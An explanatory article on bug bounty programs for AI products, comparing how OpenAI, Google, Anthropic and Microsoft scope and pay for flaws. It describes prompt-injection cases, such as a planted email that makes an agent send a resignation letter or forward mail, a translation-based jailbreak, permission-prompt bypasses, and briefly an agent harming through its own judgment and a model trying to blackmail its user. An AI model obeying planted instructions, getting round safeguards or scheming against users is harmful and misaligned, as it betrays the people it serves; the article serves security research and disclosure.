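# Bug bounty programs for AI products and machine learning software

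## What is a bug bounty, and what changes when the target is an AI product?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in a product and report them privately, under rules that the product's owner publishes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2024), describes the aim as finding vulnerabilities before adversaries exploit them. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s, and the large AI developers took up the practice in 2023. Bounties work well for the ordinary software around an AI model but less well for the model itself, which is the source of much of the argument about these programs. A bounty's rules and payments also influence which flaws researchers look for, and those may not be the ones that pose the worst risks.

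### The life of a report

In a hypothetical but typical case, a researcher has two accounts on an AI chat service. While logged in to the first, the researcher changes one number in a web request, and the server returns a saved conversation from the second. Bugcrowd, a well-known platform that runs bounties for other companies, advises its customers to give every tester two accounts for this kind of experiment. Using one's own accounts also keeps the test within rules such as those that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published on May 7, 2026. Those rules forbid researchers to compromise anyone else's account or to exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it exists.

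Before writing a report, the researcher reads the program's scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it accepts and those it excludes. The researcher then submits the report through the platform. Anthropic uses HackerOne, Bugcrowd's main rival, and wants a working proof of concept and steps its staff can reproduce.

The next step is triage, the first review, in which someone reproduces the flaw, checks it against the scope and earlier reports, and rates its severity. A vendor (the company that owns the product) can do this itself or buy the service from the platform. In the paid version that HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works* describes, an AI system reads the report, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. It forwards the report to the validation team, leaves it for a human intake analyst or, if it has enough information and confidence, closes it automatically. A human analyst on the validation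 team then writes a summary with steps to reproduce the flaw, and suggests an award from the program's price table and a severity under CVSS, a standard scoring system for software flaws. At Bugcrowd, an application security engineer does the equivalent work and assigns a priority from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational, no reward).

A report that fails triage can lower the researcher's reputation score. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, the score rises seven points for a flaw that the vendor resolves, stays the same for an accurate report that needs no action, and falls five points for a report with no valid issue and ten for spam. Duplicate reports can also go unpaid. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw, and pays once when several flaws share a single underlying cause.

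The vendor makes the final decision on a report after the platform gives its recommendation. In its handbook page *HackerOne Process*, the software company GitLab tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation, calculate the severity score and open an internal issue for the engineers. Bugcrowd asks its customers to accept triaged reports within five days, and warns that long delays are associated with fewer active researchers and fewer submissions. Its system prompts the customer for the reward when the customer accepts a report, so the researcher can be paid well before the repair, which usually follows days to weeks later. In the invented case, an engineer makes a small repair by adding a check that the person requesting a conversation owns it. On HackerOne, the researcher may then retest before the vendor marks the report resolved.

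Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. For software that customers install themselves, publication often includes a CVE, a public identifier for one known vulnerability. Researchers who follow the rules get a safe harbor, the vendor's promise not to take legal action against them.

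### What a bounty is not

Bug bounties are one of several ways companies get outsiders to look for flaws, and people use the names for these methods loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020) describes a White House memorandum that grouped bounties and hired testing under vulnerability disclosure. The methods differ in who may test and what earns money.

A vulnerability disclosure program, in the narrower sense, is a channel for reporting flaws whose operator promises a response but no payment. US civilian agencies must have one, while CISA treats a bounty as optional and leaves each agency to fund its own. Anthropic ran both for a time, under much the same rules, including three business days for acknowledging a report and a safe harbor. Anthropic (2026) closed the disclosure program to new reports on May 7, 2026 and sent researchers to the bounty.

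In a penetration test, the company hires specific people to attack its systems in private and normally pays for their time, whatever they find. Under a bug bounty, the company pays only for flaws it accepts, so researchers may work for a month and earn nothing.

Timed contests also pay for results, but they have a fixed target and fixed dates. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a February 2025 contest in which Anthropic invited researchers to defeat new protections on a demonstration version of one of its models. A timed contest can also become an ongoing bounty. OpenAI's biology bounty on its GPT-5.5 model was due to close on July 27, 2026, but on July 9, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would continue as an ongoing program for newer models.

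### Safeguards, jailbreaks, agents and injections

An AI product consists of a trained model and conventional code, such as login pages, databases, payment systems, and the interfaces through which other programs call the model. The chat-history flaw above is entirely in the conventional code. A model-behavior issue is an unwanted output or action that comes from the model. A chatbot that invents a court case has a model-behavior issue even if the surrounding code is correct.

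Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some come from training the model to refuse, and others are separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. Anthropic says its filters should, for example, let Claude help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

A jailbreak is a way for a user to make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), catalogs many methods, some very simple. For example, after a refusal, a user may get an answer by translating the question into a language that was rare in the model's safety training. In Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, from August 2024, a jailbreak counts as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions, rather than just one.

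An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, sending mail or running code. The agent in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, reads web pages and then clicks and types as its user would. This makes it vulnerable to third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email, page or file and the text takes control of another person's assistant. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares this to phishing, except that the AI is deceived instead of a person.

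OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email, treats the instructions as legitimate, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. If the instructions had been to forward tax documents to the attacker, the result would have been data exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls.

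Jailbreaks and third-party injections are easy to confuse because both work by feeding words to a model. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a third-party injection. That makes injection look much more like ordinary computer crime, and bounty programs have found it much easier to accept.

### Why AI targets are harder to fit

The usual bug bounty process relies on flaws being reproducible. Changing the number in the web request brings up the stranger's conversation every time, whoever tries it. But a language model can give different answers to the same input, because most products choose each word partly at random. A planted email that works against an agent once may fail the next time. Programs have had to write rules for this. For third-party prompt injection, OpenAI (2026) requires that the behavior be reproducible at least half the time. The product may also change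 during the test, so HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies setting up such programs, recommends freezing non-critical updates to the AI system while researchers are at work.

The second difficulty is repair. No single line of code makes a model obey a malicious email, so an engineer can't fix the flaw by deleting one. When OpenAI's automated attacker, an AI system trained to find injections, found a new class of attack on Atlas, the company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and strengthened the protections around it. OpenAI still wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Defenses can make attacks succeed less often. Anthropic reports that the first generation of its filters cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large gain, but it doesn't meet HackerOne's definition of "resolved", which requires that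 nobody can reproduce the flaw any longer.

This affects which findings get paid. OpenAI's first program promised credit for a unique vulnerability that led to "a code or configuration change". A missing ownership check easily meets that condition, but a way of persuading a model to comply does not. OpenAI's 2026 safety program still asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps" when a finding falls outside the listed categories. If forty different prompts all get past the same refusal, a program also has to decide whether to count them as forty flaws or one. For safety findings, HackerOne's guide suggests avoiding this question by defining the bad outcome in advance as a "flag" and attaching a fixed payment to it.

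Flaws in AI products can also harm different people. Bugcrowd advises customers who balk at paying $20,000 for a critical flaw to imagine that attackers use such a flaw to breach them tomorrow and the breach is all over the news. This argument works because the customer would bear the loss. It works less well for a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, because the user got what they asked for, no account was broken into, and the people in danger may never have used the product. NIST's taxonomy reflects this difference by adding "misuse enablement", a goal specific to generative AI, to the older attacker goals of disrupting a system, corrupting its results and stealing its data. The vendor still faces reputational and legal risks, but these may not match the size of the public harm.

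Jailbreaks and other flaws can also transfer between different companies' systems, as Longpre, Klyman and colleagues point out in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They call for shared channels to pass reports on to everyone affected, which the standard bounty lacks. Under Anthropic's old disclosure program, researchers were to send a separate report to each affected company.

### How the programs began

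OpenAI opened its bug bounty program on April 11, 2023, less than five months after it released ChatGPT, with Bugcrowd as the platform and rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported that researchers had identified 14 vulnerabilities by the next day, at an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, and one was $6,500. It was a conventional security program that covered login and authorization problems, payments, programming interfaces and plug-ins. The rules excluded incorrect or malicious content from the model, which was the subject of much of the public worry about ChatGPT.

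The US government pushed for something broader that summer. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a set of voluntary commitments, as PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). Under the fourth item in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies would either set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for the responsible disclosure of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors" or include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. A company could therefore keep the promise by adding its chatbot to an existing security program, without paying for any reports of unsafe behavior. The commitment also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

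Two extensions followed in October. On October 12, Microsoft (2023) announced an AI bounty of up to $15,000, starting with the AI features of its Bing search engine. On October 26, *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* (Richardson and Hansen, 2023) announced that Google was extending its long-running Vulnerability Rewards Program to attacks specific to generative AI, with guidelines on what was in scope. It is hard to tell how much the White House influenced either decision. Google's post mentions the commitments, while Microsoft's credits an earlier research challenge and the company's revised severity ratings for AI flaws.

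### Three families of program

Product security bounties grew directly out of those 2023 launches. They pay for flaws in an AI company's applications, accounts, interfaces and agents, and usually anyone may take part. Anthropic's public program on HackerOne is an example. It excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, and lists an email address for reporting them. The program OpenAI launched on March 25, 2026 also belongs in this category, although it is called a Safety Bug Bounty, because it focuses on hijacked agents and leaked user data and excludes jailbreaks.

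Safeguard bounties pay for defeating the protections that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic's August 2024 initiative was invitation-only and let participants attack an unreleased protection system, in search of universal jailbreaks in fields such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's biology program takes applications, asks about affiliation and experience, and requires those it accepts to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programs are secretive because a successful entry is a working method for getting dangerous information out of a model, but the secrecy also means that outsiders learn much less about what they find.

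Bounties for open-source machine learning software cover the free code that companies and hobbyists use to train, store and run models. A typical flaw might be in the code that opens downloaded model files, and might let a file's creator run commands on the computer of anyone who loads it. These bugs and most of their fixes are conventional, but paying for the bounties is difficult. Many of these projects are maintained by volunteers who have no budget for rewards, and the companies that depend on the code do not own it, so a sponsor from outside the project has to fund the bounty.

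## Which findings count as vulnerabilities, and which as model behavior?

In their general bounty programs, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft separate vulnerabilities from model behavior in roughly the same way. All four accept reports of flaws that expose one customer's data to another, and none offers the public a reward just for getting a chatbot to say something it shouldn't. They disagree about some of the cases in between, and their stated reasons don't always fit the reports they accept.

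Four invented reports make the programs easier to compare. In the first, a chatbot gives a customer a rude reply. In the second, a user talks the chatbot into revealing its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the conversation starts. In the third, a researcher sends an email that makes an AI assistant forward its owner's mail to a stranger. The fourth describes a way for one customer to read another's chats.

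### OpenAI: from harmful words to harmful actions

When OpenAI opened its first bounty program in April 2023, it ruled out rewards for problems with the content of the model's answers unless they also had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. OpenAI explained on the program's Bugcrowd page, as quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It wrote that these issues often needed substantial research, and asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

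Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium agreed, telling SiliconANGLE (2023) that harmful output was a real risk but "more of an issue with the training model itself" than a specific bug. Bischoping added that companies often limit a program's scope so that they can follow up on every report, and may adjust that scope over time.

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI opened the Safety Bug Bounty alongside its older program, which it now calls the Security Bug Bounty. The new program accepts issues that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. Staff from both programs triage the reports and can move them between the two.

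Much of the Safety Bug Bounty concerns agents. OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injection if the attacker's text reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. It also accepts reports of an agent performing a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or taking some other harmful action, if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. As worded, these last two categories don't require an attacker, so an agent that did serious damage through its own bad judgment might qualify, even though that would be purely a model-behavior issue. Researchers may also test connections through MCP, a standard for linking AI models to outside tools, as long as they obey the terms of service of any other company involved.

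Some categories protect OpenAI itself. The company pays for reports of ways to make a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, and of ways to get around bans, account restrictions or controls on automated use. Reports of access to features or data beyond a user's permissions go to the Security Bug Bounty.

Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are a jailbreak that makes the model use rude language and one that returns information people could easily find with a search engine. OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have a discrete remedy, and it periodically runs private campaigns on jailbreaks in fields such as biology. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes OpenAI as excluding disallowed content because it is "complex and not addressable through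 traditional security fixes", almost the same reason OpenAI gave in 2023.

OpenAI probably made this partial change because its products changed. In April 2023, ChatGPT mostly produced text, while an agent with access to a mailbox can send email. OpenAI now pays for reports of some harmful actions by a model, but its treatment of harmful text has barely changed. It also kept the traditional definition of a vulnerability for other purposes. Under a policy of November 20, 2025, it assigns CVE identifiers to technical flaws that could compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). The most recent revision of its security bounty concerned payments and bonuses, as Pogorelec (2026) reported on November 3 in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

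### Google: whose account does the attack change?

Google published more detailed rules much earlier, in October 2023, in a table that marked each attack scenario as in or out of scope (Google, 2023). Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* later included the same criteria.

Whether a prompt injection counted as a vulnerability depended on whose account it affected. Google accepted injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or assets. It rejected reports of forbidden, misleading or false content generated "in your own session", and gave jailbreaks and hallucinations as examples.

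Google also considered the consequences of attacks on the model itself. Recovering training data counted only if the data was sensitive and not public. Stealing a model counted only if the attacker extracted the exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a confidential model. An input that made a model misclassify something counted if it reliably fooled a security control, but an odd answer with no plausible route to harm did not. Google excluded harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible, such as getting harmful information that was already online.

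These criteria belonged to a program for abuse risks, which Google distinguishes from security vulnerabilities. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature that the company wants to keep. One of Google's examples is changing a business's rating on Google Maps by posting many fake reviews that its systems fail to catch. Google can't sensibly abolish reviews, so it has to make the abuse harder at scale. Google was paying for reports of problems like this, which have no simple fix, well before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty.

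On October 6, 2025, Google moved AI issues from the abuse program into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's Parsons and Bennett as admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". The most serious of the new program's eight categories covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, other accepted findings include leaks of sensitive information, theft of model parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment and persistent denial of service. Google also accepts phishing attacks that plant convincing content on a Google-branded site without a warning that a user created it.

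Google still excludes content issues. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain why in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Google wants people to report these issues through the feedback function inside each product, because it records details the safety teams need to diagnose the behavior, such as the model version and the user's context. Kotsovinos and Flynn also write that fixing the behavior takes long-term safety training across the whole model.

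The argument about context is fairly weak, since a bounty program can ask for the same details. Microsoft, for example, tells researchers to get the conversation's ID by typing a short command into Copilot, its AI assistant, and to include the ID in their report. The argument about training is better. A bounty program has to put a price on each report, but if a model learns to refuse from many examples, it's hard to say how much any one was worth.

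Press accounts disagree about whether the new program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek wrote that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were all out of scope, while TechRadar listed prompt injection among the covered vulnerabilities. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes Google's own examples of qualifying bugs, including an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that summarizes a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Both are prompt injections, so the exclusion can't cover all of them. It makes sense if it refers to direct injection, in which users type instructions to their own chatbot to get content it would otherwise refuse to produce. That matches the distinction in the 2023 criteria between a victim's account and the researcher's own session.

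### Anthropic and Microsoft: two narrower programs

Anthropic limits its security bounty to vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". Its rules of May 7, 2026 therefore exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and promise no payment for reports sent to a separate email address.

The rules are less clear about agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands, and the company accepts reports of ways to bypass that request. But it warned researchers that it would probably close many of these reports as duplicates, because it was already working on a broader fix. In one optional mode, Claude Code can edit every file in its working folder without asking, and other software may then run those files. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because the user chose that mode.

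There is no specific rule for third-party prompt injection. A researcher who reported the planted email would have to persuade Anthropic that the fault was in the product's code or permissions. Anthropic could instead classify the fault as a problem with the model's response, which would put it out of scope.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on April 7, 2026, covers the consumer versions of Copilot. It excludes attempts to leak the system prompt, content issues, and prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also excludes hallucinations in which the model appears to run code but doesn't. A chatbot can print a believable result for a command it never ran, which a researcher may mistake for control of Microsoft's server.

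Microsoft sets the severity of AI flaws in a separate, undated classification. It rates an injection as critical if an attacker can use it to take another user's data or perform privileged actions for that user without any interaction from the victim. If the victim has to click something, the rating falls to important.

Microsoft investigates some content issues, although its bounty doesn't pay for them. Researchers can report them under the label "AI derived harm", in categories that range from help with chemical weapons to profanity. Staff decide whether each report is in scope for investigation but don't give it a severity rating. They consider how deep the model's answer goes, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model.

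Microsoft used to accept more reports about model behavior. ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000* reported that the 2023 program accepted ways to bypass Bing chat's restrictions on behavior or session length. The current rules wouldn't cover a bypass that affected only the person who used it. In September 2025, Microsoft also removed a "model manipulation" category from its rewards table. OpenAI now accepts more reports than it used to, and the two companies' rules on agents look quite similar.

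Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, whose public programs exclude general jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks Copilot through a weakness in an OpenAI model may therefore get no public bounty from either company.

### The four reports in each program

The table shows how the rules apply to the four invented reports. "Accepted" means the type of flaw is in scope, though the company could still reject a particular report as a duplicate or for too little evidence.

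| Program and date of rules | Rude reply | Revealed system prompt | Planted email forwards mail | One customer reads another's chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Out of scope | Not listed by name; may qualify if it exposes proprietary information | Accepted by the Safety Bug Bounty if it works reliably | Accepted by the Security Bug Bounty |
| Google, 2023 criteria and October 2025 program | Out of scope; use in-product feedback | Accepted under the 2023 criteria only if the prompt contains sensitive information | Accepted | Accepted |
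| Anthropic, May 2026 | Out of scope; use the separate email address | No specific rule | No specific rule; depends on whether Anthropic blames the product or the model's response | Accepted |
| Microsoft, April 2026 | No reward; can be reported as "AI derived harm" | Out of scope | Accepted; more severe if the victim doesn't have to do anything | Accepted if the exposed chats are confidential |

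The programs agree most about the rude reply and the exposed chats. A flaw can also come from the model and still be a vulnerability. The chats in the earlier example were exposed by a flaw in conventional code, but a researcher might also find a prompt that makes the model repeat another customer's messages. Microsoft calls this input extraction and rates it as important if the messages are confidential, but as low, which earns nothing, if the information is general or public. What the attacker gets seems to matter more than whether the fault is in the code or the model.

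Companies disagree most about system prompts. HackerOne's guide for companies lists leaks of confidential system prompts as AI security vulnerabilities. Its sample severity table rates exposing hidden system prompts or sensitive request headers as high, but leaking non-sensitive information, such as the model's original prompt, as low. Microsoft doesn't consider extracting a system prompt a vulnerability. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps, so a researcher who extracts one may only have recovered a public document.

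Google's 2023 rule is the most sensible of these because it depends on what the system prompt contains. A leak could do real damage if a company has put a password or a customer's details in the prompt, but there is little to protect if the prompt only tells the chatbot to be concise and polite. HackerOne's advice is easier to understand given that many of its customers build their own chatbots and may have put confidential business rules in the prompt.

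### The tests behind the rules

Four questions explain most of these decisions: whether the attack harms anyone other than the user, whether it crosses a permission boundary, whether there is a discrete fix, and whether the AI provides anything a search engine doesn't. No company applies all four consistently.

The question about victims explains most of these decisions. Google and Microsoft accept prompt injections against other people but reject those that users perform on themselves. Companies also count themselves as victims. OpenAI pays for reports of ways to evade its bans, and Google pays for reports of ways to steal its models. Companies are less willing to count the public. The general programs exclude even a jailbreak that gives someone serious help with a weapon, although it could do far more harm than the loss of one person's email.

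GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, applies the permission test most explicitly. Its rules for GitHub Copilot, as of November 2026, cover a coding agent that works in one repository (a project's collection of code) at a time. GitHub doesn't pay if planted text merely changes what the agent does in that repository. It may pay if the agent reaches a different repository, or if the agent's changes get past a review that the repository requires. Under its rule "Copilot proposes; you decide", GitHub also rejects reports in which planted text influenced a suggestion that the user then approved.

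This test is harder to apply to the planted email. An assistant that manages someone's mail already has permission to send messages, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything, but the owner never asked for the mail to go to a stranger. One way GitHub handles such cases is to accept reports of unauthorized actions that happen without a required confirmation. But the company also decides when its product requires confirmation. If it removes that step for convenience, some attacks may stop counting as vulnerabilities even though they have become easier. Programs that focus on the harm to the victim, as OpenAI's does, avoid this problem.

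OpenAI objected to model safety reports in 2023 because the problems lacked a discrete fix, but that test doesn't explain the current rules very well. OpenAI now accepts reports of third-party prompt injection, though it expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. Google pays for reports of abuse risks that it can only reduce. Companies also disagree on whether a fix has to change the product. Microsoft ran a temporary bounty for its workplace assistant from February 17 to March 18, 2026, open to participants in a hacking event, and excluded flaws that it addressed only by updating its documentation. Anthropic, however, may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk.

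Researchers can also go unpaid for reporting a flaw that is plainly a security problem if it has no quick fix. Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude patterns of vulnerability for which the company is "actively investigating broad mitigations". This is reasonable if Microsoft already knows about the problem and would otherwise pay for many variations of it. But outsiders can't easily tell which patterns it is investigating, so they may spend weeks on a report that is ineligible for a reward.

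Comparing a model's answer with what a search engine can find helps to separate trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones. OpenAI excludes information that people can easily find by searching, and Microsoft's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content covers only information that isn't readily available to the public. The comparison is simple for a single fact but much harder when a model gathers scattered facts, explains them to a beginner and corrects the beginner's mistakes. Every fact might be online even though no website offers the same help. Microsoft's content classification partly accounts for this with a category for answers that greatly reduce the effort, expertise or resources needed for harmful activities.

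### Should the scope be wider?

The best argument for a narrow scope is that someone has to read every report. Almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something rude or false, and a program that paid for every example would probably attract far more reports than its staff could handle. Researchers who report serious security flaws would then wait longer for an answer. Google gives a related reason in the statement SecurityWeek quotes, saying that it wants its program to provide "timely, valuable rewards" for security and abuse reports and doesn't think a reward program is the right format for content issues.

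A narrow scope also keeps the meaning of "vulnerability" fairly stable. The software company Red Hat classifies unexpected model behavior as a safety issue rather than a security vulnerability if it falls outside the model's intended design and doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Companies have long experience of rating and repairing security vulnerabilities in this narrower sense. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that AI vulnerabilities are harder to classify, report and repair because they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models.

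By contrast, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that developers should pay outsiders to look for dangerous failures in their models. If a developer tests its models carefully before release, the dangerous failures that reach the public will be the ones its tests missed. Many people already find jailbreaks for fun and post them on social media, and a reward would give them a reason to tell the developer. At a minimum, the post proposes rewards for finding substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, prompt injections and other harmful actions by agents, and scheming by a model, such as an attempt to blackmail its user. It proposes eventually adding hallucinations, once internal tests no longer find new ones.

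These arguments mostly apply to different kinds of reports. The burden on staff is a good reason to reject reports of rude replies and ordinary factual mistakes, but a much weaker reason to reject a jailbreak that could help someone kill people. A company can also accept reports of some kinds of bad content without accepting them all. It could offer fixed payments for a short list of severe outcomes, using HackerOne's method, which the guide illustrates with $250 for an image containing blood. OpenAI and Anthropic already do something like this in their private programs, but they choose who may take part.

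An easier improvement would be to publish examples. The forum post suggests that companies describe reports they have accepted and rejected and explain each decision, without including details that would help attackers. Examples would be particularly useful for rules such as OpenAI's requirement of "plausible and material harm", which careful readers could easily interpret differently. Researchers could then compare a finding with earlier decisions before working on it for weeks.

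## How much do developers pay, and for what?

OpenAI advertises up to $172,000 for a single flaw as of November 2026, but typical payments are far smaller. Earlier that year, when the maximum was $100,000, its security program paid an average of about $590 per rewarded report. Google's AI program opened in October 2025 with a maximum of $30,000, and Anthropic's highest reward in May 2026 was $10,000. The reward depends mostly on what an attacker could do with the flaw. Companies then adjust it for the product's importance and the report's quality, and some also consider who found the flaw and when.

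### Rewards by company and class of flaw

The table lists the highest reward for each class of flaw, before bonuses. Pogorelec reported OpenAI's security rewards, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gave the safety reward. For Google, SecurityWeek covered the two most serious classes, and McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, covered phishing and model theft. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* covered manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and VPNHub covered denial of service (making a service unusable for other people). Microsoft's figure is the maximum from its 2023 launch, and the company has since changed its rewards table.

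| Program and date of price | Class of flaw | Highest reward before bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty, November 2026 | Exceptional critical flaw | $100,000 |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty, November 2026 | Other critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Abuse or safety issue, such as a hijacked agent | $7,500 |
| Google AI program, October 2025 | Changing a victim's account or data | $20,000 in flagship products; $15,000 in standard ones |
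| Google AI program, October 2025 | Leaking sensitive data | $15,000 in flagship and standard products; $10,000 in others |
| Google AI program, October 2025 | Phishing, model theft, or manipulation of a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Google AI program, October 2025 | Denial of service against other users | $100 in standard products |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Flaw in infrastructure or code | $10,000 (lowest reward $100) |
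| Microsoft, October 2023 | Flaw in the AI features of Bing | $15,000 |

### OpenAI: the biggest increase was in the middle

When OpenAI launched its program in 2023, the maximum reward was $20,000, but flaws in some of the products in scope couldn't earn that much, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000 on March 26, 2025. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reserved that sum for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings" and announced temporary promotions that paid extra for certain categories of report.

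OpenAI announced its next revision on November 2, 2026. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, encouraged independent researchers to look for vulnerabilities "that our testing may have missed". OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, so it has less reason to pay outsiders for flaws the models can find and more reason to pay well for the rest.

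According to Pogorelec, OpenAI raised its reward ranges for findings rated medium or above, and their midpoints are now, on average, more than four times what they were. The highest base reward stayed at $100,000. Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, reported that OpenAI was quadrupling its rewards, which is true of only part of the price list. The fourfold figure leaves out low-severity findings, so if most rewarded reports are minor, the average payment will rise by much less than a factor of four.

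The new ceiling of $172,000 comes from three kinds of bonus. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, particularly one with a reliable proof of concept. A good proof of concept isolates the bug, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates the damage, which helps engineers develop a fix. OpenAI also has a five-tier loyalty program, with larger bonuses for researchers at higher tiers, and runs short campaigns that set aside money for people who test newly launched features.

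Together, these bonuses can add 72% to the largest base reward. Adding 72% to a $30,000 reward would bring the total to $51,600, although campaign bonuses come from separate pools and may not grow in proportion to the base. A newcomer and a veteran can now receive different amounts for equally good reports of the same flaw. This gives OpenAI a way to keep experienced researchers, but it also means that someone submitting a first report cannot earn the advertised maximum.

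OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward. It also promised to top up bounties from the previous 30 days if the findings would have earned more under the new ranges. Without that promise, researchers who had just been paid would have earned less than if they had waited to report.

When the Safety Bug Bounty launched in March 2026, it paid at most $7,500, less than a tenth of the security program's maximum at the time. According to SecurityWeek, researchers could earn up to that amount for a severe, consistently reproducible issue if they also recommended clear steps or mitigations. That last condition is difficult to meet for prompt injection, which OpenAI doesn't expect anyone to solve completely. A researcher might still suggest a partial measure, such as making the agent ask before it sends mail.

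OpenAI pays more for some safety findings. In July 2026, it raised the prize for a universal jailbreak in its separate biology program from $25,000 to $50,000.

### Google: how $20,000 becomes $30,000

Google's price list has eight categories, which TechRadar lists as S1, S2 and A1 through A6. The letters probably stand for security and abuse, since Google merged its reward tables for the two. The most serious category is "rogue actions", Google's term for attacks that change a victim's account or data. The second covers leaks of sensitive data. Rewards are much lower for the rest, which include phishing, model theft and unauthorized use of features.

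Google's AI bug bounty covers an issue only if interacting with a generative AI system is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A researcher who accessed someone's Gemini conversations through an ordinary coding error, without involving the model, would therefore need to check Google's older security program for the reward amount.

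Google also divides its products into three tiers. The flagship tier includes the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps, and the main Workspace applications such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier includes AI Studio (a tool for developers) and Jules (a coding agent). Most other AI integrations fall into the lowest tier.

A product's tier affects some rewards more than others. Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's data in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one, but the maximum for a leak of sensitive data is $15,000 in either. Google may have reasoned that stolen data does the same damage wherever it came from, while an attacker who controls Gmail can do more damage than one who controls a less widely used tool.

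Bonuses for report quality and novelty can then raise the payment. In the rules that VPNHub quotes, Google says it adopted the same multipliers as its general security program, and that they could raise a single reward to as much as $30,000. The combined effect is at most half the base reward:

$20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000

If the same multiplier applied to a $15,000 data leak, the researcher would get $22,500. The quality bonus depends on how well the researcher demonstrates and explains the flaw, while the novelty bonus presumably depends on whether Google has seen the technique before. A well-written report of a familiar attack might therefore earn only the quality bonus.

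Some coverage did not clearly separate base rewards from bonuses. Infosecurity Magazine began its article with "base rewards of up to $30,000", but later correctly gave the highest base reward as $20,000. The difference matters to researchers deciding whether to spend a month on a target, because they can't count on the extra $10,000.

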